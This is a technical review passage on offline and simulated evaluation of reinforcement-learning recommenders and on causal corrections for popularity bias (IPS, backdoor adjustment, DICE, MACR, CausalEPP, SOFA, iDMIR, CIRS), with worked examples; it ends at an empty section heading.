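In the usual offline test, researchers hide some of each user's recorded clicks, train the recommender on the rest, and measure the hit rate, or how often a hidden item appears among the recommendations. But the hidden clicks depend on what the old recommender showed. If it showed the commuter a prank clip when a new policy would have shown a guitar lesson, the lesson counts as a miss even if the commuter would have loved it.

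The test also starts from the recorded history each time, so a policy that would play ten prank clips in a row is never tested on a user who has just watched nine of them. In *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) therefore consider such tests unsuitable for reinforcement learning. The tests cannot show the expected benefits of planning ahead, and they hide serious faults in some policies.

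Held-out data can mislead even about single recommendations. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked 123 recommender configurations twice, once by held-out viewing and once by KuaiRec's test matrix, which records nearly every user's response to every video. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

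On KuaiRec, τ was negative for every version of the held-out test, ranging from −0.59 to −0.17. At −0.5, the held-out and full-matrix rankings put three-quarters of all pairs in opposite order. The configuration that did best on the full matrix never placed higher than 27th on held-out data. On MovieLens film ratings, τ was mostly positive but weak, at 0.43 or less.

### Three substitutes for live users

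Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the matrix in *KuaiRec* from 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, chosen so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. For 15 days, they then inserted the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's Kuaishou feed. The matrix is 99.6% full, and the gaps are videos from creators whom users had blocked.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for a full matrix favours popular videos. They compared six user features and six video features with those of the whole platform and found no significant differences. The features included age, location and type of background music, but not a video's popularity or how much a person watched.

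The reversed rankings may arise partly because the training data exclude every viewing in the matrix, and so contain no viewings of the 3,327 test videos by these 1,411 users. A recommender could wrongly learn that these users avoid the videos, and the mistake would raise its score on the held-out test, which also excludes those viewings.

Simulations using KuaiRec treat the recorded watch ratio as the user's true, unchanging preference. But if a user swiped a clip away because they had already seen nine similar ones, the dataset records a low ratio, and the clip gets that low value in every simulated session.

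To build the second dataset, *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) randomly replaced some recommendations in live Kuaishou feeds with videos from a pool of 7,583. Over about two weeks, 27,285 users saw these random videos 1,186,059 times, or about 43 times per user. The version for simulated tests, KuaiRand-Pure, uses a click as the sign of preference. Random insertion removes popularity's influence on which videos users are shown, but not any influence it has on clicks.

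These exposures cover less than 0.6% of the 207 million possible pairs of users and videos, so a model has to predict the rest. *EasyRL4Rec* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a software library for such tests, does this with matrix factorisation. Most of the preferences treated as true are therefore predictions. This calls for caution, because in the *KuaiRec* experiments the ranking of eight recommenders changed when Gao and colleagues hid parts of the full matrix, in some tests even when they hid cells at random. Predicting the missing values only partly solved this problem.

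*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) built a simulator with no real users from the records of hundreds of millions of customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. One network was trained to generate customers, and others to imitate how customers and the site's search engine respond to each other. A policy trained in this simulator raised revenue on the real site by more than 2% compared with ordinary supervised training. But a powerful learning algorithm could also do well in the simulator and badly on the real site, and the simulator was less accurate for policies that departed further from past recommendations.

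In the version that Gao and colleagues used for *CIRS*, a customer is a list of 88 numbers and a recommendation is a list of 27. The simulator returns a score from 0 to 10, which serves as the true preference. The recommendations are not real products, so none of them can be popular, and tests on the simulator cannot reveal popularity bias. According to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a recommendation also has no effect on the simulated customer's next round.

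### The exit rule

None of these substitutes gets bored, so Gao and colleagues added an exit rule, which makes a simulated user leave after too much repetition.

The version in Gao and colleagues' 2023 study has two settings, a window of $N$ rounds and a tolerance of $M$ videos. Write $C_t$ for the set of categories of the video in round $t$. The session ends in that round if

$$\#\{\,j \in \{1,\dots,N\} : C_{t-j} \cap C_t \neq \emptyset\,\} > M$$

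The user leaves if more than $M$ of the previous $N$ videos share a category with the new one. The main tests used $M = 0$ and $N = 4$, so a session ended if the new video shared a category with any of the previous four. No video could appear twice, and sessions lasted at most 30 rounds. Each policy's score was its cumulative reward, averaged over 100 sessions.

Suppose the commuter has time for six videos and would watch 90% of any prank clip, 85% of a cooking video, 80% of a guitar lesson, 75% of a chess video and 70% of a football video. The video that triggers the exit gets no reward, as in *CIRS*.

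| Six videos | Reward without the exit rule | Session ends at | Reward with the exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only prank clips | 5.40 | Second video | 0.90 |
| Prank clips and cooking videos in turn | 5.25 | Third video | 1.75 |
| Prank, cooking, guitar, chess, football, prank | 4.90 | No early exit | 4.90 |

The rule exactly reverses the ranking. The varied sequence can return to pranks in the sixth round because the first clip is then five rounds back, just outside the window.

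*CIRS* uses a different exit rule for each test bed. In VirtualTaobao, which has no categories, the session ends if the numbers describing the new recommendation are too close to those of any of the last five. For KuaiRec, the rule checks only the last video, but the paper describes an exit when "more than" one of the checked videos shares a category with the new one. As written, this could never happen, so the rule was presumably "at least one".

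### Is the test circular?

The researchers assume that repetition ends a session, then report that methods built to avoid repetition produce longer sessions. With a rule this strict, a varied sequence can score higher even if the user dislikes most of it. If the commuter would watch only 10% of the cooking, guitar, chess and football videos, the varied sequence would still score 2.20, compared with 0.90 for the prank clips.

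The test is somewhat informative, because a policy must learn to vary its recommendations while keeping them appealing, and many fail to do so. But the researchers tuned each method's settings in the same simulated environments they used to compare the methods. If a method had an adjustable preference for variety, they could therefore tune that preference to fit the simulation's rule.

The choice of window also affects which method performs best. The reinforcement learning methods in *CIRS* lost their advantage on KuaiRec once the window reached four rounds, and at five they did worse than the ordinary click predictor used to train them. In the 2023 study, by contrast, longer windows favoured the new method.

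Gao and colleagues defend the rule with evidence from real users, who watched less of each video after more repetition and were less likely to return the next day. Even if repetition caused both effects, this evidence supports only a gradual loss of interest. The same Kuaishou logs contain more than 31,000 views by people who had watched about 50 videos with the same tag within an hour. Under the main rule, a simulated user would have left at the second such video if the first was among the previous four. The students in Kim and Lee's study had longer sessions when the videos beside the player all came from one category.

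Under a gradual rule, the result would depend on how quickly interest falls. If each prank clip among the previous four lowered the next one's value by 3% of its original 0.90, six prank clips would earn 5.02 and beat the varied sequence from the table. At 5% they would earn 4.77 and narrowly lose. Even at 10% they would earn 4.14, almost twice as much as the varied sequence of videos that the commuter dislikes. Using such a rule would require a good estimate of the decline, which the logs cannot provide while scrolling speed and other confounders distort them.

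Yu and colleagues' library also includes a fixed-length test with no exit rule. Running both tests would show how much of a method's lead comes from the exit rule. However, the fixed-length test has the opposite bias because it doesn't penalize repetition.

### Concentration across users

The exit rule applies to one session at a time, so a policy that showed every user the same varied sequence would pass, even though a handful of videos would get all the exposure.

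This may have happened in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Four policies kept KuaiRec users for almost all of the 30 rounds, but their coverage was only 0.0015 to 0.0021. The paper loosely describes coverage as the share of possible states and actions that a policy explores. If it is the share of the 3,327 videos, these policies showed only five to seven different videos across all users. They must then have repeated videos within a session, which one of the library's settings allows. Five is also the smallest number of videos that a policy can rotate indefinitely under a four-round window. Another policy, DQN, had a coverage of 0.0505, or about 168 videos on the same reading, but its sessions lasted only 16 rounds. Long sessions are therefore not evidence against popularity bias unless researchers also report how exposure is spread across the catalogue.

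### Estimating a policy's value from logs

Off-policy evaluation avoids the exit rule by estimating how a new policy would have done from sessions that real people ended when they wanted to. It uses the same session weights as training by reweighting. With $n$ logged sessions, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of session $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward in its round $t$.

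Few logged sessions resemble what the new policy would do. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice in each round, and the old policy made that choice half the time. Over ten rounds, only one logged session in 1,024 matches the new policy's choices in every round. Each matching session gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero, so a million logged sessions provide fewer than 1,000 useful ones.

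Levine and colleagues note that evaluations of recommenders typically treat each recommendation as a separate decision. This avoids multiplying the ratios over a session, but it also leaves out how earlier recommendations affect later responses, which a test for overexposure has to measure.

A larger log reduces the variance but does not help with hidden confounding. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) construct an example with one niche item and one of general appeal. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users are chess fans. A chess video satisfies every fan and nobody else, while a prank clip satisfies 70% of each group. The old recommender knows who the fans are and shows the chess video to 90% of them and to 10% of the others, but the log doesn't record who is a fan.

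The chess video then has 420 displays and 360 satisfied viewers. An analyst who estimates its propensity from the log gets 0.42 for everyone, and the weighted estimate of its success rate is 360/0.42/1,000, or 86%. The prank clip's estimate is 70%, so the analyst recommends the chess video for everybody, though it would satisfy only 40% of them. Using the true propensity of 0.9 for fans gives 360/0.9/1,000, the correct 40%.

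The standard checks do not detect the error. One check is whether the weights average 1. Here they do, because 420 displays with a weight of 1/0.42 add up to 1,000, and there are 1,000 users. Jeunen and London prove that the average is 1 in expectation for any new policy when the analyst estimates propensities from overall frequencies. Another check compares the propensities with how often each item appears in the log, but the two match automatically if the analyst calculated the propensities from those frequencies.

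A platform can avoid the problem by recording the probability of each recommendation at the time it makes the recommendation. Outside researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities. YouTube's engineers also had to estimate them, although they took each user's recorded history into account. The probabilities are known for KuaiRand's random videos, because every video in the pool had the same chance of being the replacement, whatever the user's tastes. But because these videos are scattered among Kuaishou's ordinary recommendations, they provide a fair test only of single recommendations, not of a whole session under a new policy.

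## Removing popularity from predicted preference

A policy that learns from predicted preferences inherits any popularity bias in the predictions. Researchers have mainly tried two causal corrections. Reweighting gives more weight to responses that are rare in the log, to make up for the greater exposure of popular items. Adjustment estimates how popularity changes the response, then compares all items at the same levels of popularity. Researchers first used both to correct single predictions and later built them into simulated users that train a policy.

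### Reweighting rare responses

Ideally, a platform would fit its predictions to every user's response to every item. With $\delta_{ui}$ for the prediction error for user $u$ and item $i$, it would minimise the average error over all users and items:

$$L = \frac{1}{|U||I|}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\delta_{ui}$$

The log contains only some of these responses. Let $o_{ui}$ be 1 if it contains the response and 0 if not, and let $p_{ui}$ be the probability that it does. This propensity covers more than exposure, because a rating enters the log only if the user also decides to give one. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each recorded error by its propensity:

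$$L_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{|U||I|}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\frac{o_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}$$

Since $o_{ui}$ equals 1 with probability $p_{ui}$, the ratio $o_{ui}/p_{ui}$ is 1 on average, so $L_{\text{IPS}}$ equals $L$ on average. The off-policy correction of a policy gradient also divides by a propensity.

Weighting the likes increases the variance of the estimates. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users would like a prank clip and 200 would like a chess video. The log contains a random half of all responses to the clip but only 1% of responses to the chess video. Each recorded like therefore counts as 2 for the clip and 100 for the chess video, and both estimates average 200. But the log contains, on average, only two likes of the chess video. There is a 13% chance that it contains none, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 14% chance that it contains at least four, which gives an estimate of 400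 or more. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 14 for the clip and 141 for the chess video.

Capping the weights reduces this variance but adds bias. If propensities below 5% are treated as 5%, each like of the chess video counts as 20 likes. The standard deviation then falls to 28, but the average estimate falls from 200 to 40.

Researchers usually have to estimate the propensities. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, describe two common methods. One assumes that the propensity depends only on the item and estimates it from the item's number of recorded responses. The other corrects for positivity bias, the tendency of people to rate what they like. It compares ordinary ratings with a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items, using Bayes' rule:

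$$P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{rating } r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{recorded})\,P(\text{recorded})}{P(r)}$$

In Yahoo!R3, a dataset of song ratings, five-star ratings make up 24.6% of the ratings for songs that users chose themselves but only 2.6% of the ratings for randomly chosen songs. The log of ratings for self-chosen songs contains about 2% of all possible ratings. A five-star rating has about an 18% chance of appearing in this log, so it gets a weight of 5.4. If users chose songs to rate at random, every rating would get a weight of about 51.

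Weights that depend only on the item do not change a video's average rating or click rate, because all responses to that video get the same weight. They affect predictions only because models such as matrix factorisation use one set of numbers per user for all items, and reweighting makes those numbers fit unpopular items better.

In simulations by Huang and colleagues, correcting for popularity or positivity alone worked well when that factor dominated, but poorly when the other also mattered. Correcting for both requires estimating a propensity for every combination of item and rating. Yahoo!R3 has 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs, but its 1,000 songs average only about 1.4 five-star ratings each. Huang and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates, which made the combined correction more reliable than correcting for either factor alone.

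### SOFA, a debiased simulator

SOFA, a simulator from 2020, uses IPS to correct the preferences it predicts from logged data for the simulated users that train a policy. Huang (2024) explains in *Learning Recommender Systems from Biased User Interactions* that without this correction, the log's bias passes into the predicted ratings, then into the simulated clicks, and finally into the policy.

SOFA fits a matrix factorisation model with IPS weights and predicts a rating for every user-item pair. The policy then recommends one item per round for ten rounds. The simulated user clicks an item if its predicted rating is above 3 and the policy has not already recommended it, and skips it otherwise. The reward is 1 for a click and −2 for a skip.

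To test the correction, Huang trained one policy in SOFA and an identical one in the same simulator without the weights. Huang then tested both in a third simulator, built from ratings of randomly chosen items. The experiments used artificial data and two real datasets, Yahoo!R3 and one in which 290 shoppers rated 300 coats.

The weights reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.26 to 1.52 on Yahoo!R3 and from 1.22 to 1.13 on the coat data. They raised the accuracy of predicted clicks and skips from 76% to 89% on Yahoo!R3, but accuracy stayed at 83% on the coat data. Accuracy is a weak measure here because users dislike most randomly chosen items. In the artificial data, only 8.8% of ratings were above 3, so always predicting a skip would have been right 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for SOFA's predictions.

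The policies' performance is better evidence. During training, the uncorrected simulator produced more clicks because it overestimated how much users would like items. In the test, the policy trained in SOFA usually got more clicks. The exception was a version of the Yahoo!R3 test that limited recommendations to the ten randomly chosen songs each user had rated. There, the two policies did about equally well. When the policies could recommend any song, 99% of the ratings in the test were predictions.

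Huang also varied the strength of the bias in the artificial data. When more than half of the process that selected ratings was biased, the SOFA policy did better over both five and ten rounds. With less bias, it did about as well over five rounds but worse over ten, probably because the noise from the weights exceeded the benefit.

These experiments show that reweighting a simulated user can improve a many-round policy, but not that it makes the policy favour popular items less. Huang measured clicks but not how popular the recommended items were. On Yahoo!R3 and the artificial data, the weights corrected for positivity bias rather than popularity bias. On the coat data, they depended on features of the shoppers and coats, and may have captured a mixture of biases.

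The best policy design can also vary between datasets, even with a debiased simulator. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues used SOFA to compare ways of summarising a user's history in *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022). An attention network, which weighs past items by relevance, did best on Yahoo!R3, but a simpler network did best on the coat data.

### Comparing items at equal popularity

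In the earlier example of two videos, A had the higher raw click rate only because the platform had mostly shown it while it was popular. Each video had 1,000 of the 2,000 displays, so item-based weights would be equal and would leave A ahead by 19% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues instead average over the levels of popularity, $z$:

$$P(C \mid U, do(I)) = \sum_z P(C \mid U, I, z)\,P(z)$$

This is called backdoor adjustment because it blocks the backdoor path from exposure to clicks that runs through popularity. Splitting the click probability by popularity level gives a sum weighted by $P(z \mid U, I)$. If the platform intervenes to set the item, the causal graph loses its arrow from popularity to exposure. Without that arrow, popularity no longer depends on which item the platform shows, so the weight becomes $P(z)$. The intervention doesn't change how users respond at a given popularity or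 how common each popularity level is, so an analyst can estimate both from the log.

Weighting each popularity level by one half gives click rates of 15% for A and 21% for B. IPS gives the same rates if the propensities depend on popularity as well as the item. Of the 1,000 displays of a popular video, 900 were of A, so the 180 clicks A received while popular count as 180/0.9 = 200. The ten clicks it received while unpopular count as 10/0.1 = 100. The total is 300 clicks for 2,000 displays, or 15%, and the same calculation gives 21% for B.

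Real catalogues have too many items and levels of popularity for such a table. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model that scores each item as

$$\text{score}(u,i) = m(u,i) \times z_i^{\gamma}$$

where $m$ is how well the item matches the user, $z_i$ is the item's share of all clicks in that period, and γ sets the strength of popularity's effect. Training raises the scores of items a user clicked above those of items the user did not click, using each item's popularity at the time. If popularity already explains an item's clicks, its match score need not be high.

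To make recommendations, the system uses an adjusted score, which is $m(u,i)$ times the average of $z^{\gamma}$. That average is the same for all items, so the system can drop it and rank by the match alone. Zhang and colleagues call this method PD. With γ = 0.1, an item 100 times as popular as another has an unadjusted score 58% higher for the same match. If the unadjusted scores fitted to the log are 0.60 for a popular video and 0.50 for one with a hundredth of its popularity, dividing 0.60 by 1.58 to remove the effect of popularity gives 0.38, so the less popular video is the better match.

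The formula assumes that popularity multiplies every item's appeal by the same factor. In the two-video example, popularity doubles A's click rate but raises B's by only 63%, so no single γ fits both. The formula also assumes that popularity influences every user equally.

A second method, PDA, puts a chosen amount of popularity back. It forecasts each item's popularity from its last two periods:

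$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i^{T} + \alpha\,(z_i^{T} - z_i^{T-1})$$

If a video's share of clicks rose from 0.2% to 0.3% and α is 0.5, the forecast share is 0.35%. PDA then multiplies the match score by $\tilde{z}_i^{\gamma}$, which amounts to the intervention $do(Z=\tilde{z})$.

Zhang and colleagues trained on nine periods and tested on a tenth. The table shows recall, the share of the items a user chose in the test period that appeared in the top 20 recommendations.

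| Method | Kuaishou | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54% | 2.74% | 5.53% |
| Popularity removed (PD) | 1.43% | 4.53% | 7.15% |
| Matrix factorisation with forecast popularity added | 2.01% | 4.86% | 10.72% |
| Popularity removed, then forecast added (PDA) | 2.88% | 5.65% | 13.98% |

Removing popularity helped most on Kuaishou, where popularity changed fastest, so part of the gain may come from discarding outdated popularity. On all three datasets, adding forecast popularity to ordinary matrix factorisation worked better than removing popularity. Recall also depends on which items the platforms showed users, so PDA's high recall is not evidence of less popularity bias.

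The evidence for PD is more direct. PD spread its recommendations more evenly than matrix factorisation did across Zhang and colleagues' ten popularity groups. PDA adds popularity back, which should tilt recommendations towards popular items again.

### Separating interest from conformity

DICE, another method from 2021, gives each user and item two lists of numbers, one for interest and one for conformity. Either can cause a click, so a click on an unpopular video is stronger evidence of interest than a click on a popular one. DICE builds its training examples on this principle. The original study tested DICE on data rebalanced to spread interactions evenly over items. On the ordinary later data that Zhang and colleagues used, DICE's recall was about the same as matrix factorisation's or slightly lower. On Kuaishou and Tencent, DICE also gave the most popular items a smaller share of recommendations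 than they had of the training data, and moderately popular items a larger share. DICE's apparent success therefore depends on whether the test data contain popularity bias.

*Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MACR, a method that treats an item's popularity as a direct cause of clicks, separate from how well the item matches the user. MACR also allows for some users conforming more than others. It estimates how much of an item's score would remain without any match, and subtracts that amount. Suppose a popular video scores 0.6, of which 0.3 would remain without the match, and an obscure one scores 0.5, of which 0.1 would remain. The corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the obscure video ranks first. A video's general quality also raises its score for everybody, so this subtraction can penalise good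 videos, just as subtracting an item's mean reward can.

Tan and colleagues argue that users need different amounts of correction for popularity. On Douban, about 33,000 users made at least half their choices from the most popular 10% of films, while about 15,000 made fewer than half. About two-thirds of users switched groups over time, although some of that switching may reflect what the site showed them.

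Their method, CausalEPP, measures a user's *personal popularity*, $s_u$, as the share of the user's recent choices that were among the most popular 20% of items. The effect of conformity on the score is

$$c_{ui} = e^{-\alpha|s_u - z_i|} \times z_i \times h_i$$

where $h_i$ is a number learned for each item. The exponential is meant to strengthen popularity's effect when the user's taste for popular items matches the item's popularity. A separate number for each item represents its quality. The method also forecasts both $s_u$ and $z_i$ before making recommendations.

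The table gives recall in the top 20 when Tan and colleagues applied each correction to matrix factorisation, using product reviews from Ciao, music reviews from Amazon, and film ratings from Douban.

| Method | Ciao | Amazon | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.07% | 3.62% | 2.23% |
| IPS | 1.09% | 3.78% | 2.20% |
| DICE | 1.45% | 3.57% | 2.02% |
| MACR | 1.82% | 4.63% | 3.88% |
| PD | 1.77% | 4.18% | 3.55% |
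| PDA | 1.89% | 6.56% | 4.08% |
| CausalEPP with forecasts | 3.22% | 8.66% | 4.90% |

IPS had little effect, while MACR and PD improved recall on all three datasets. With LightGCN, a stronger base model, MACR and PD both slightly lowered recall on the Amazon data.

CausalEPP did best, but personal popularity may not be the main reason. Removing the exponential term during training lowered performance by only 3.2%, compared with 8.8% for removing the quality term. The formula also compares quantities on very different scales. $s_u$ runs from 0 to 1, while $z_i$ is one item's share of all interactions, which averages about 0.00004 on Douban, so the difference between them depends almost entirely on $s_u$. With α = 0.5, the exponential term is 0.95 for a user who makes 10% of choices from popular items and 0.67 for one who makes 80%. Unless the software rescales these quantities, the formula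 gives popularity less weight for users who choose popular items more often.

The quality term also reintroduces popularity, because it is trained to rank items by their total interactions. An item with a high total because of early luck therefore gets a high quality score. Setting popularity's effect to the same average value for every item lowered performance by 41%. Tan and colleagues conclude that eliminating popularity harms recommendations, but their test data came from the same sites, so part of the drop comes from losing information about what people were likely to see.

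### Popularity that changes with the season

*Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) builds changes in popularity over time into a simulated user. Its example is a shop where Christmas trees and pumpkins are equally popular over the year but peak in different months. Suppose each accounts for 13% of displays in its best month and 1% in every other month, an average of 2%. Fixed propensities give every display of either product a weight of 50 (1/0.02). In December, a pumpkin display should count as 100 and a tree display as about 8, so the fixed weights make pumpkins count too little and trees too much.

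Huang proves that IPS with fixed propensities is no longer correct on average when selection bias changes over time, and proposes separate propensities for each period. Li and colleagues instead include current popularity in a causal user model called iDMIR. The model describes each round with two equations:

$$s_t = \rho(s_{t-1}, G_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t, a_t, z_t, c)$$

The user's hidden preferences $s_t$ depend on earlier preferences and on the behaviour of the user's social contacts, $G_t$. The response $y_t$ depends on those preferences, the recommended item $a_t$, its current popularity $z_t$, and a hidden context $c$ that stays fixed. To predict what would happen if the system recommended a given item, the model averages over the likely values of what it cannot observe:

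$$P(y_t \mid h_t, do(a_t)) = \int P(y_t \mid s_t, a_t, z_t, c)\,P(s_t \mid h_t, a_t)\,P(c \mid h_t)\,ds_t\,dc$$

where $h_t$ stands for the recorded history and present conditions, including popularity.

iDMIR predicts the response at an item's present popularity, whereas PD averages over levels of popularity. A video therefore still gets extra predicted clicks while it is popular, and a policy trained against iDMIR can keep recommending popular items because they are popular. That may be right for Christmas trees, which people want more in December, but the model has no variable for the season, so it cannot separate this demand from people following the crowd.

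Li and colleagues train the policy with value learning. The policy separately summarises the items a user liked and the items the user rejected, then subtracts one summary from the other. This avoids treating unseen items as dislikes, which would penalise unpopular items most. After training the policy, they also retrain the user model on the simulated sessions. Those sessions come from the user model, so they contain no new information about real users.

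### What the identification theorems assume

A hidden variable is *identifiable* if enough data of the right kind would determine it. In their first theorem, Li and colleagues show that the effect of a recommendation can be calculated once the model has recovered the joint distribution of the relevant variables, including the user's previous hidden preferences. The theorem also requires the causal graph to be correct.

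A second theorem concerns recovering the preferences themselves, with each component determined up to a reversible change of scale. It requires three conditions:

- The probability density of the hidden variables is smooth and positive everywhere.
- The components are independent of one another, given the past and the user's social contacts.
- The behaviour of social contacts varies enough. If $n$ numbers describe a user's preferences, there must be $2n+1$ sufficiently different states of the social network, which comes to 129 for 64 numbers.

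A further result covers the fixed context, under an additional condition on how the hidden variables vary with the network.

The experiments do not meet these conditions. The proof requires a reversible response function, meaning that different hidden states always produce different responses, but a response of only 0 or 1 cannot distinguish all combinations of preferences. The software also calculates preferences as a single exact value, while the proof assumes a smooth, positive density. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that iDMIR recovered anyone's true preferences.

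### How iDMIR performed

Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated users built from three review sites, Ciao, Epinions and Yelp. They fitted ordinary matrix factorisation to the logs and treated its predictions as the users' true preferences. A simulated user's interest in an item fell each time the system recommended it again. The table compares iDMIR with SOFA and PDQ, another method that reweights the data for its user model. It also includes GAIL, which learns by imitating logged behaviour. The hit rate covers the top 20 items, and a higher diversity score means more varied recommendations.

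| | Ciao: hit rate | Ciao: diversity | Epinions: hit rate | Epinions: diversity | Yelp: hit rate | Yelp: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDMIR | 50.0% | 0.34 | 57.2% | 0.47 | 64.1% | 0.35 |
| PDQ | 40.9% | 0.14 | 52.9% | 0.20 | 63.2% | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 46.1% | 0.15 | 42.3% | 0.23 | 47.3% | 0.42 |
| SOFA | 33.4% | 0.08 | 29.5% | 0.09 | 40.7% | 0.29 |

iDMIR had the highest hit rate on every site. It also had the most varied recommendations on Ciao and Epinions, though not on Yelp, where its lead in accuracy over PDQ was small. PDA reached hit rates of only 20.5% to 28.4%, but it isn't a many-round method, so the comparison says little about its causal correction. Adding the causal user model to other reinforcement learning methods also improved their results.

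These experiments can't show that iDMIR removes popularity bias. Matrix factorisation tends to overrate popular items, so the simulated users probably like such items more than real people would. A policy that corrected this error perfectly would therefore score lower in the experiments. Li and colleagues also do not report how popular the recommended items were.

### When the assumptions fail

IPS is sensitive to errors in small propensities. If the true propensity is 1% and the estimate is 2%, the weight is 50 instead of 100, which halves the item's estimated number of likes. The same one-percentage-point error at a true propensity of 50% changes the weight only from 2 to 1.96. A platform can record the probability that it will show an item, but not the probability that the user will then decide to rate it.

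Both IPS and backdoor adjustment also need examples of each item under the relevant conditions. IPS reweights logged examples, so it cannot help with an item that is missing from the log. Backdoor adjustment needs examples of each item at each level of popularity, or a formula that fills the gaps. PD's formula fills them by assuming that popularity has the same proportional effect on every item. Results were far worse when Zhang and colleagues gave each item a single popularity value for the entire training period. They attribute this to having only one level per item, which makes it impossible to separate a popular item's appeal from the effect of its popularity.

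Neither correction works if an important confounder is missing from the log. In the earlier Christmas film example, PD would attribute some of the extra interest in December to conformity and rank the film too low. IPS fails in cases like the chess example, where the log did not identify the fans, because the estimated propensities are wrong. No statistical test on the log can establish that it contains every confounder.

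### A substitute for hidden confounders

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, try to infer the missing confounders from the pattern of what each person watches. They give the example of a film fan who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, in an area where few foreign films are available. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. The deconfounded recommender gives them more weight because the fan had few chances to see such films and liked both.

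The method has two stages. It first models which films each user has rated, without looking at the ratings, and calculates an expected exposure $\hat{a}_{ui}$ for every user and film. It then includes this number when predicting the rating:

$$y_{ui} = \theta_u^{\top}\beta_i\,a_{ui} + \gamma_u\,\hat{a}_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here $a_{ui}$ is 1 if the user rated the film and 0 otherwise, $\theta_u$ and $\beta_i$ describe the user's tastes and the film's attributes, and $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is random error. The expected exposure substitutes for the hidden confounder, and $\gamma_u$ measures its effect on that user's ratings.

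The reasoning is that a confounder which affects many films leaves a pattern in what people watch. For example, someone's location might make dozens of foreign films harder to find. If the exposure model accounts for all such patterns, so that a user's exposures look independent given the model, it has also captured the influence of location, even if it doesn't identify location as the cause.

Using an exposure model to remove popularity from predicted preference requires the model to fit well, which an analyst can check. The analyst cannot check for a confounder that affects only one film, because it leaves no pattern across films. The model can also predict exposure too well. If it gives chess fans a 100% chance of seeing a chess video and everyone else no chance, the analyst cannot compare users with the same expected exposure but different actual exposure, because the log contains none.

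Wang and colleagues found that the method predicted ratings better than existing approaches and was more robust to hidden confounding. However, their simulations favoured the method because they generated exposures in almost the same way as the exposure model assumes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge published examples in which causal effects cannot be recovered from such data, but argue that those examples rest on different assumptions.

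The method also cannot represent a sudden rise in a film's popularity, only constant popularity, because it gives each user and film a single description for the whole log. If a celebrity's recommendation makes a film popular for a week, both exposure and clicks may rise, but the expected exposure will not show when or why they rose.

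## Simulated users that tire of repetition

The counterfactual interactive recommender system (CIRS) trains its policy on simulated users whose satisfaction falls with repetition. Correcting a user model for popularity doesn't make the simulated user tire of anything, so a policy trained on the corrected model can still recommend the same kind of video, such as prank clips, indefinitely.

### Interest and overexposure

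Many user models treat a response to a video as a direct measure of interest in it. Gao and colleagues draw a causal graph for CIRS in which satisfaction has two causes. One is intrinsic interest, which depends on the user and the item and never changes. The other is overexposure, which depends on what the user has seen recently. For user $u$ and item $i$ at time $t$, overexposure is

$$e_t(u,i) = \alpha_u\,\beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\left(-\frac{t-t_l}{\tau} \times \text{dist}(i,i_l)\right)$$

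The sum covers every item $i_l$ that the user saw earlier in the same session, at time $t_l$. For KuaiRec videos, dist is the Hamming distance, which counts the category tags that one video has and the other lacks. The constant τ controls how quickly the effect fades. The sensitivity $\alpha_u$ is higher for users who tire easily, and $\beta_i$ is higher for items that become tiresome quickly. Gao and colleagues suggest that a pop song would have a higher β than a piece of classical music.

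Predicted satisfaction is the estimated interest, $\hat{y}$, reduced by overexposure:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\hat{y}}{1+e_t}$$

Suppose that both sensitivities and τ equal 1, and that the commuter has just watched two videos tagged only "prank". A third prank video has a distance of 0 from both, so each adds exp(0) = 1 to $e$, which is then 2. If the commuter's interest in the third video is 0.9, predicted satisfaction is 0.9/3, or 0.30. A video tagged only "cooking" has a distance of 2 from each of the two prank videos. They were watched one and two steps ago, so they add exp(−2) + exp(−4), about 0.15. With an interest of 0.5, the cooking video scores 0.5/1.15, or 0.43, and is the better choice.

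The formula multiplies elapsed time by the distance between two videos, so when that distance is zero, the effect of the earlier video never fades. A prank clip still counts in full against the next one after 50 cooking videos, and only a new session resets the sum. In the Kuaishou logs, however, users watched more of a video when more time had passed since the last one with the same tag, which suggests that the effect does fade. Adding a constant to every distance would make it fade in the formula too. With a constant of 0.5, the contribution of an identical clip would fall from 0.61 after one step to 0.08 after five.

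Extra tags cause a different problem. A video tagged "prank, family, food" and one tagged "prank, sport, travel" have a distance of 4, so showing one right after the other adds only 0.02 to overexposure and barely lowers the training reward. But the two share a category, so the exit rule in the KuaiRec test would end the session.

### Recomputing exposure for a new policy

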